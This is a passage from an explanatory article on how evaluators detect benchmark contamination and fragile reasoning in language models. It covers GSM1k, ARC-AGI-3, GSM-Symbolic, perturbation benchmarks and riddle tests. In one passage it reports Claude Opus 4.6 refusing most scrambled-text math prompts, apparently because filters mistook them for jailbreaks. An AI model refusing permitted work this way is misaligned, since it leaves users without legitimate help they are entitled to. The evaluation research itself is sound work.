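| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |

The largest gap is 8 points. People often quote 13%, which comes from a May 2024 summary on Scale's website of the work by Zhang and colleagues. The final paper includes results from as late as July 2024 and replaces that figure.

None of these models has a reasoning mode, although the worked examples in the prompt led them to write out short solutions. The gaps also depend on the prompt. When the researchers used worked examples from outside GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's gap shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, while Math-Shepherd's barely changed.

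### Why the strongest models showed little gap

Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations. The developers of the strongest models may have removed test questions from the training data more carefully, or their models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The researchers lean towards the second because only the largest model in the Mistral family showed no sign of a gap, and a company would be unlikely to clean the data for only one of its models.

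If that is right, a gap of zero doesn't show that the training data was clean, because a model that can already solve a problem gains nothing from having seen it. GSM8K had become too easy to reveal much about the best models, whatever was in their training data.

At the other end of the table, Phi-2 still solved half of the new problems despite its 6.3-point gap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even models with large gaps can reason. The result rules out that Phi-2 had merely stored GSM8K's answers, but it may still have been applying recalled methods.

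### How closely the gap followed signs of memorisation

If stored test questions caused the gaps, models that found GSM8K's text more predictable should have larger ones. For each model whose probabilities they could obtain, Zhang and colleagues calculated the average log probability per character of the test questions:

(1/*c*) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here *c* is the number of characters, and each term is the log probability of the next fragment of text given everything before it. Dividing by *c* allows a fair comparison between models that split text into fragments of different sizes.

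The relationship was positive but weak. The paper calls its main figure, 0.36, a squared correlation in one place and a plain rank correlation in another. The web summary gives a squared value of 0.32. If 0.36 is the plain rank correlation, its square is only 0.13. The paper's Kendall's τ, another rank measure, is 0.29, which fits this weaker reading better.

The exceptions help explain why the link was weak. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps, but GSM8K's text was not especially predictable to it. Math-Shepherd's developers had used synthetic data to train a separate model to score each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this exposed Math-Shepherd to correct reasoning for GSM8K problems without the questions themselves. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems and the text was highly predictable to them.

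A developer can also produce a gap without any copied questions, by collecting training data that resembles the benchmark or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it. A matched set may miss the effect of training on similar problems, because that training can raise the old and new scores together. Researchers have since found such problems in Olmo 3's training data.

### Questions dated after the cutoff

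Scale paid annotators about $180,000 for GSM1k. Using questions that other people publish anyway, and keeping only those that appeared after the model's cutoff, is much cheaper. LiveCodeBench does this with programming contests and MathArena with mathematics competitions, while LiveBench regularly adds new questions to a general test. Anyone can inspect the questions and repeat the test. Wu and colleagues used the same principle when they compared Qwen2.5's completions of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

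The evaluator can't control the difficulty of new questions, and this year's competition may be harder or easier than last year's. One remedy is to test several models with different training cutoffs and plot their accuracy by the month the questions were published. If all the models do worse from the same month, the questions probably became harder. If each does worse from its own cutoff, recall is the better explanation.

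New questions don't stay new for long, either, because the next model may train on them. A recent date also doesn't guarantee unfamiliar content. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after the model's cutoff. The model can't have read about that challenge, but the game is a sequel, and players had been writing about the original for years.

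### Permanently private sets

A private test set doesn't expire on a known date, but it can leak even if nobody publishes it, because testing a commercial model requires sending the questions to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k, assuming that developers don't usually train on such data. As a precaution, they held back a few finished problems from every model. If a later model did much better on the exposed problems than on the ones held back, the evaluator would have reason to suspect a leak.

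They also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three open models from different lineages reached 95%. That deadline has passed, so evaluators can no longer assume that models haven't seen GSM1k.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, separates its private questions by how much exposure they get. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its latest benchmark, describes 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games for testing models through their developers' servers, and 55 fully private games for a competition. Lukas Donkers, one of the designers, says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that the private games are kept secret because AI companies could train on them if they leaked.

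Keeping questions secret creates problems for everyone else. *Schema* (2026), a study of a system that plays these games, uses only the 25 public ones because the foundation doesn't release the others for general academic use. The public games are a poor substitute because they are easier and involve different rules. ARC Prize reports that one successful competitor found that tests on the public games didn't reliably predict leaderboard results. Outsiders also can't check a private set for faulty questions, the way OpenAI's engineers checked SWE-bench Verified.

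### Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

New arithmetic problems still use familiar methods. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, is meant to require new methods as well. On each turn, the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and replies with one action: a key press, an undo or a click on a cell. It gets no explanation of what the actions do or how to win, so it has to find out by trying things. It then has to plan a way through several levels that combine the rules in harder ways.

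The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter. This is what the foundation means by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games. But OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

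The score depends on how many actions the system needs. *Schema* gives this formula for a completed level:

level score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

Here *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline, roughly the median among people who finished the level, and *a* is the number the system took. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and each game's score is capped so that fast play on some levels can't make up for unfinished ones. The penalty for extra actions is meant to discourage blind search. In a trial competition in 2025, the two best entries tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination, and the winner scored 12.58%.

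No leading model reached 1% when the benchmark came out. The foundation's April paper lists Claude Opus 4.6 first, at 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. However, it described a stricter human baseline, which may explain part of the difference.

In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model scored 30.16% on the semi-private games. The previous record was 7.8%, set by GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize ran Claude Opus 5 only at High reasoning effort, the setting below the maximum.

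### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores for one model on the same semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ mainly because of what the model can remember from one turn to the next.

With the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense the history when it grows too long. The table shows the score at each level of reasoning effort.

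| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures come from different effort settings, but the gap is large in every row. With the Standard harness, Astra did better with reasoning off than at low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. Perhaps without hidden reasoning, the model does more of its reasoning in the visible reply and so keeps more of it.

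The extra memory preserves what the model has worked out so far, which is part of adapting to a new situation, and doesn't tell it the rules of any game. The 99.9% is therefore evidence that Astra can learn games of this type very well when it keeps its earlier reasoning. The 62.7% shows that it learns less reliably when it has to decide what to write down. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so the Standard harness also tests them under unusual conditions.

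Only Astra's Standard score is comparable with other companies' scores under that harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% under that harness. OpenAI had already shown in July that retaining reasoning and condensing history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Even the Standard harness may not treat all companies equally. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the dispute was about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's already had.

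Neither figure measures how unfamiliar the games were to Astra. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. First-time human players use some of their actions to find out how a game works. A system could need fewer of those actions because it infers the rules quickly, or because its training included many games with similar rules. ARC Prize regards the result as real progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. It notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

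### Training on close imitations

The earlier ARC benchmarks show how a developer could prepare a model for private questions without seeing them. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. According to the foundation's paper, this could produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most of what a private set might contain.

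The foundation believes that something like this happened to both benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. Its main example comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model in reasoning mode. The prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model wrote in its working that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. This strongly suggests that the training data contained plenty of ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that material raised the score.

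A matched set has to resemble the original closely for the comparison to be fair, as GSM1k does GSM8K. But the closer the resemblance, the more a model gains on both sets from training on imitations of the original. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation instead made the private games deliberately different from the public ones. The private games are also harder, so a lower score on them doesn't by itself indicate memorisation.

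Software written for the test can give a similar advantage. Researchers at Duke University built a harness for Claude Opus 4.6 around a few public games. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

An evaluator can check whether a gain extends beyond ARC-AGI-3 by testing the model on games of the same general type from a different designer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes such a test, which used Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzles. Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common rules before making any moves, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

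Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, although his test can't identify what Anthropic used. Opus 5 and Astra both appeared after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that one weak result could be an isolated lapse, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a much lower total score. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

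Kamradt's objection is fair for a single game, and settling the matter would take results from many more unfamiliar games. Opus 5's description of the puzzle before its first move is harder to dismiss, because the model hadn't yet had a chance to learn the rules by playing. Evaluators could look for similar cases in ARC Prize's records, which include the models' written reasoning. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote out a winning strategy for each public game and used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it step by step. The same comparison could show whether a model states a rule before anything in the game has revealed it.

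## Changing how a question looks while keeping its answer

Matched sets such as GSM1k are expensive to write, and nobody can be sure that the new questions are exactly as hard as the old ones. An evaluator can partly avoid these problems by altering existing questions without changing their answers, then comparing a model's answers to both versions.

### Six common changes

The table shows six such changes to the tank problem: "A tap fills an empty 60-litre tank at 5 litres a minute. How many minutes does this take?"

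| Change | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Water enters an empty 60-litre tank at 5 litres a minute. After how many minutes is it full?" | 12 |
| New names and numbers in a fixed template | "A hose fills an empty 90-litre barrel at 6 litres a minute. How many minutes does this take?" | 15 |
| Typing errors | "A tap filks an empty 60-litre tnak at 5 litres a minute." | 12 |
| Reordered options | The choices 10, 12, 15 and 20 become 20, 15, 10 and 12 | 12, now the fourth choice |
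| Irrelevant sentence | "The tank has a green lid." | 12 |
| Reversible encoding | "minute. a litres 5 at tank 60-litre empty an fills tap A", with a note that the words are in reverse order | 12 |

Paraphrasing covers several different edits. *perturber* (2026) describes a service for generating question variants. The service treats new vocabulary and new grammar as separate changes, and also offers double negatives, plainer language, and translation into another language and back. Free paraphrasing mixes these edits and can make a question easier or harder, so an unchanged average score may hide gains on some questions and losses on others.

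*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which reordering the answer options lowered accuracy on MMLU. The evaluator has to leave out questions with options such as "both A and B", because reordering changes what those options mean.

### What makes a variant valid

A lower score on the variants tells the evaluator something about the model only if the variants are fair. Four rules cover most of the ways they can go wrong:

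1. Keep everything the solver needs. Without the word "empty", the tank problem doesn't say how much water was there at the start.
2. Add no ambiguity. "A second tap delivers 3 litres a minute" could mean that both taps are running.
3. Hold the difficulty constant. A tank of 8,736 litres and a flow of 112 litres a minute turn an easy question into long division.
4. Make sure that people can still solve it with the instructions the model gets.

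Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used a judge model to check 100 examples of their variants for each pairing of a benchmark with a type of change. For the riskiest changes, such as typing errors and deleted function words, three experts also labelled 35 examples per pairing. The variant kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases. This check covers the first rule well, but a question can keep all its information and still become harder to read.

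Evaluators can also limit which parts of a question can be reworded. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) tests whether models can translate theorems into Lean, a formal language for mathematics. It uses 60 fixed rewriting rules, each with a textbook reference to show that the meaning stays the same, and hides all formulas first so that no rule can alter them.

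### New numbers and harder arithmetic

As the tank problem showed earlier, new numbers expose a stored answer but not a recalled method. They can also make the calculation harder. Models often split a long number into several fragments, and long numbers are rarer in training text. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, measure this burden by adding up the logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in a question:

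number load = Σ log₁₀(*n*)

The original tank problem has a load of log₁₀(60) + log₁₀(5), or 2.48. Replacing its numbers with 90 and 6 raises the load to 2.73, and replacing them with 8,736 and 112 raises it to 5.99. An evaluator can compare the loads of the original and altered problems before testing any model.

Another approach is to leave the numbers unchanged. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) alters the text of a fixed set of 100 GSM8K problems without changing their meaning.

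### From functional benchmarks to GSM-Symbolic

A functional benchmark stores each problem as a short program instead of fixed text. Running the program with new inputs produces a new question and its answer. Srivastava and colleagues built one in early 2024 from MATH, the collection of competition problems that MATH-500 comes from.

The best-known test of this type appeared that October. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, working mainly at Apple, made templates from 100 GSM8K problems:

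1. Mark the names and numbers in the problem that can change.
2. List the values each may take, with conditions such as divisibility, so that the answer stays a whole number.
3. Check by program that none of the original values remain in the template, and that putting them back gives the original answer.
4. Fill in the template 50 times with different values.
5. Read ten of the resulting questions by hand.
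6. After testing, review any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

This produced 5,000 questions, or 50 versions of the same 100-question test. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on them. Most had no reasoning mode, but the set included o1-mini and o1-preview, two early reasoning models from OpenAI. The prompt contained eight worked examples, which led the models to write out their steps.

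Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the new versions, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. The gap between a model's best and worst scores across versions was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation for the drops. They also proposed that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning.

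The variation only weakly supports that view. If a model has an 85% chance of solving each question, its best and worst scores on 50 tests of 100 questions would differ by about 16 points through chance alone. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) called for better statistics in such work in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, the month after GSM-Symbolic appeared.

Długosz and colleagues later reran 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had chosen number ranges to match the originals closely. After Długosz and colleagues allowed for number size, half of the remaining significant effects disappeared.

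They also tested the eight affected models with four new prompts. Two laid out the worked solutions differently, and two asked for a short Python program to do the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant with any of the four prompts.

A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that a model was unaffected, especially with only 100 original questions. Scores in GSM-Symbolic also fell fairly consistently across models. But all 25 models answered the same 100 originals, so if those questions happened to have easy numbers, most of the models would do worse on the variants for that reason alone. The results suggest that some small models relied on familiar problems, but they don't support a general claim that language models can't reason.

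### Irrelevant sentences

Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops when they added a sentence that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem about how many kiwis Oliver has, he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but "five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Llama3-8B and even o1-mini, a reasoning model, subtracted five and answered 185.

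Adding an irrelevant sentence to the problems cut accuracy by over 65% for Phi-3-mini, the worst affected model. GPT-4o's score dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%, according to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant sentence, didn't generally bring their scores back up. This looks like good evidence that the models were recalling a method, subtracting a number when it appeared next to a word like "smaller".

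The test depends, however, on the added sentences being irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated it with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new sentences for 945 problems. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each sentence could reasonably affect the answer, and found only 117 that could not.

One sentence that passed was about a discount on 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller order. In one that failed, reviewers had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which would change his total. With all 945 sentences, the models' accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study, but with only the 117 that passed, it dropped by 0 to 2 points, and none of those drops was distinguishable from zero.

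The post concludes that the original findings no longer describe leading models. But GPT-4o, from 2024, also did well on the approved sentences, so the result reflects the choice of sentences more than progress since then. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the sentences in screening, while Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a second judge, would have kept 36%. GPT-5.5 may therefore have removed some fair sentences that happen to mislead language models. The post defends models that leave small fruit out of the count, arguing that nobody would mention the size unless it mattered. That seems generous when the question is only how many kiwis Oliver has.

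Human judges could settle which sentences are fair. Until they do, both the size of the original drops and the claim that newer models have overcome the problem are in doubt. The post also omits the reasoning-mode setting for the two Claude models.

### The Robust Reasoning Benchmark

Reversible encodings avoid arguments about meaning, because a program can turn the variant back into the original exactly. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, applied 13 such transformations to the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025:

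- Three change the words. They insert "not not" before numbers and adjectives, swap words for their opposites, or wrap words in meaningless labels, so that "prime" might become "2(prime)".
- Three mix the problem with another one, line by line, word by word or character by character.
- Three reverse the order of the sentences, of the words, or of the characters within each word.
- Four write the text into a grid, for instance in a zigzag or around the edge of a rectangle.

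The prompt explained the rule in plain English for every change except the double negatives, and told the model to decode the problem before solving it. Golikov and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 at its extra-high reasoning setting and Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. The open models also write out their reasoning. The table shows the average drop in accuracy for five of the eight models.

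| Model | Average drop |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude Opus 4.6 appears to be about as fragile as a model with 7 billion parameters, but Golikov and colleagues attribute its drop in score mainly to refusals. It refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. They suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as a jailbreak attempt, though they didn't test this. Refusals count as failures, so the score doesn't measure whether the model could have solved those problems.

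The drops in the open models' scores also need careful interpretation. Qwen3 scored 0% when the characters of two problems alternated. Language models process text in fragments that are often several characters long, so breaking a text into single characters greatly changes their input. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text snaked through a grid horizontally and 65% when it ran vertically. The mathematics was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from reading the grid.

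Decoding also uses up some of the roughly 32,000 fragments a model could write, and Golikov and colleagues counted any answer that reached this limit as wrong. In a separate experiment, they gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and marked only the last. Every open model did worse on that problem than when it came alone, so long earlier working can reduce accuracy. A model that decodes a problem correctly may then solve it less well because of the text it has just written.

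A single robustness score can combine refusals, errors in decoding the altered question, answers cut off by the length limit and mistakes in mathematics. An evaluator can separate these by recording each type of failure and running a separate test that asks the model only to restore the original text. If the model restores the text correctly but gets the problem wrong, the mistake is in how it solved the problem.

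GPT-5.4's 3% drop is good evidence that it can decode unusual text and doesn't need the familiar layout, but it doesn't show that the model worked the answers out. Both sets of AIME problems are public, and Qwen2.5 could already complete some of the 2024 ones from memory. A model that decodes one of these problems could then recognise it and recall the answer.

### Brittlebench and written-out reasoning

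Romanou and colleagues tested everyday changes, such as typing errors, on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA and LogiQA. The models had to reply with the letter of their answer. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

They sorted the changes into four groups. For each group, the table shows the drop in percentage points caused by the worst change, averaged over the six benchmarks. Because these are the worst cases, a typical change has a smaller effect.

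| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing the questions did little harm to the models' performance, except GPT-5's. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may cope well with rewording, or that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language.

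They also calculate how much of a model's inconsistency comes from the form of a question and how much from some questions being harder than others:

brittleness = variance within questions / total variance

Suppose a model answers ten versions of each of two questions. It gets all ten versions of the first question right and five versions of the second. The variance within each question is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second, an average of 0.125. The variance over all 20 answers is 0.1875, so brittleness is 0.125 divided by 0.1875, or two thirds. Brittleness was above a quarter for the commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. Each model answered each version only once, so these figures also include any random variation between runs.

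Romanou and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write out its reasoning, and tested it on questions with typing errors, deleted function words and extra spaces. Writing out its reasoning improved its accuracy, correcting 2.4 times as many answers as it made wrong. But the changes to the questions still lowered its score by 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without written reasoning. The drop was therefore about 15% smaller (the paper gives 17%).

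### Typing errors with reasoning mode on and off

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested GPT-5.4 both with its reasoning mode off and with it set to high. They put one typo in 10% of the words, either replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key or swapping two adjacent characters. They used 100 questions from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (practical common sense) and HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues).

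GPT-5.4 did about equally well in both modes on clean text. The table shows how many percentage points it lost.

| Benchmark | Wrong key, reasoning off | Wrong key, reasoning on | Swap, reasoning off | Swap, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 11 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| PIQA | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| HellaSwag | 6 | 23 | −3 | 8 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| Average | 9.3 | 14.7 | 5.0 | 8.7 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the model more fragile, perhaps because the model carries an early misreading through more steps. The averages fit that view, but most of the difference for wrong keys comes from HellaSwag. Without it, reasoning adds less than 2 points to the loss, and on PIQA reasoning helped. With only 100 questions per benchmark, the results are better evidence that reasoning doesn't remove the sensitivity than that it increases it.

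Some of the variants also break the first validity rule. If a swap turns a 45-litre tank into a 54-litre one, the time to fill it at 5 litres a minute changes from 9 minutes to 10.8. The answer key still has 9, so a model that correctly solves the altered question is marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that when four smaller open models had solved a clean GSM8K problem, swapping characters made them fail 77% of the time if the swap affected a number, and 33% of the time otherwise. They say that damaged numbers can't be recovered from the altered text. The GSM8K losses therefore partly measure missing information, and an evaluator who wants to test reading or reasoning should leave the digits unchanged.

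### Why a small change can break an answer

Zhu and colleagues also looked inside the four open models. A typing error often splits a familiar word into unusual fragments. These fragments get a disproportionate share of the model's attention, which is how it weighs other parts of the text as it processes each fragment. Fillers such as "um" lengthen the question but leave its words intact, and adding them had almost no effect on accuracy.

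To separate the two kinds of damage, they repaired each on its own. When they restored only the attention pattern from the clean question, accuracy fell further in three of the four models. Restoring only the fragments clearly helped just one model. Restoring both recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models.

Fragmentation doesn't fully explain the size of the losses. In the main test, swapping characters lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K by 28 points, but in a smaller experiment designed to isolate fragmentation, the same rate of swapping lowered its score by about one point.

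The effects of changes that leave every word correctly spelled need a different explanation. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) altered 677 GSM8K problems by replacing the characters' names or rewriting amounts, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They tested three small open models without a reasoning mode, and counted a flip when a model got the original right and the variant wrong.

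| Model | Flips, all changes | Flips, new names | Flips, rewritten amounts | Failures fixed by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

The flip rates look too high. By this definition, a model can't flip on more problems than it originally solved, so Mistral-7B must have solved at least 63% of the problems with rewritten amounts. Zhu and colleagues found that a later version of the same model solved about 40% of GSM8K. The two tests used different prompts, but the gap is large, and the flip count may include problems the model got wrong both times.

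The internal comparison is more informative. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate what it would predict if it stopped at any one of them. Han and colleagues did this for each original and its variant, and noted the first layer at which the two predictions differed. This happened about two layers earlier on problems that flipped than on the others. On stable problems, the later layers kept the difference between the two versions small. In Mistral-7B, that difference was 1.7 times as large for flipped problems as for stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the last layer.

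The patching column shows where Han and colleagues could undo the failure. They ran the model on the variant and replaced part of its internal state at one layer with the state from the original question. In Llama-3-8B, this restored the right answer in 43 of 60 failures, which suggests that the error passed through a few identifiable layers. It hardly ever worked in the other two models, where the disturbance had spread more widely. Attempts at lasting repairs fixed at most 12.2% of Llama-3-8B's failures, 7.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's and 5.2% of Mistral-7B's. The three models are similar in size but failed on the same trivial edits in different ways, so a correction that helps one may do little for another.

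## Changing a familiar question so that the remembered answer is wrong

Rewording a question doesn't reveal recall if the model can handle the new wording and still remember the answer, as GPT-5.4 may have done with the scrambled AIME problems. An evaluator can test for this by editing the question so that its correct answer changes, then counting remembered-answer errors, which are replies that still give the old answer.

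### How to run the test

1. Choose a well-known question and ask it several times, to check that the model reliably gets it right.
2. Make the smallest edit that changes the answer, and write down both the old answer and the new one.
3. Ask people who haven't seen the answer key to solve the altered version. Discard it if they disagree, or if anyone can defend the old answer.
4. Give the model the altered version several times, each time in a new conversation.
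5. Sort the replies into the new answer, the old answer, other wrong answers, and replies that are missing or unreadable.
6. Report the old answers as a share of all wrong answers, alongside the score.

The repetition in the first step prevents a false result. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each question in a set. If the evaluator keeps only the questions the model got right on a single attempt, its score on those questions will fall from 100% to about 80% on the next attempt, even if the edits have no effect.

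The last two steps matter because a lower score has many possible causes. The edit may have made the question harder or the wording clumsy, but those causes should produce a variety of wrong answers. If a model gets 40 altered questions wrong and gives the old answer to 30 of them, something about the original questions is influencing its answers. This reasoning works best when the model has to supply a number or phrase itself. If a test offers four options, including the old answer, a model that picks at random among the three wrong ones will choose the old answer a third of the time.

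Even a clear excess of old answers doesn't prove that the model had stored them. In the leaking tank problem, anyone who overlooks the leak will answer 12, whether or not they have seen the original. The evaluator can check for this with an unfamiliar problem of the same form, such as one about a leaking 75-litre trough filled at 3 litres a minute. If the model ignores the leak just as often there, the cause is careless reading or a recalled method rather than a stored answer.

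### Riddles with the trick removed

Riddles suit this test because their answers are all over the internet, and changing a few words can remove the trick. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles and wrote an altered version of each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is just the next day. In another, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so there are four people.

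The researchers gave all 60 questions to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. On average, the models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly but 50.7% of the altered ones. The researchers also tested 100 adults, who each answered three riddles of each kind on paper with no time limit. The adults did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% of the genuine ones.

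The table gives each model's accuracy in percent. The last column shows how many of the genuine riddles the model could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of each riddle's text.

| Model | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
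| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the genuine riddles and worst on the altered ones, where the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 beat it by more than 20 points.

Models that completed more riddles also tended to solve more of the genuine ones, but stronger models may simply be better at both. Fascendini and colleagues therefore looked at individual riddles, allowing for differences between models and between riddles. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle rose by 43%, and its odds of solving the altered version fell by 24%. General ability can't easily explain this, because a more able model should do better on both versions. This result is the study's best evidence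 that memory caused many of the errors.

Memorizing a riddle doesn't always make a model fail an altered version of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, yet solved 86% of the altered ones.

The researchers also recorded whether each reply was based on a trick reading or a literal reading of the question. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% were based on a trick reading. That figure can include errors that don't come from remembered answers, because a model can also invent a trick unrelated to the original riddle. A remembered answer could also be scored as correct. For the altered cowboy riddle, one accepted reply was that the horse's name is Sunday and the cowboy left on an actual Monday, since nothing in the question rules it out.

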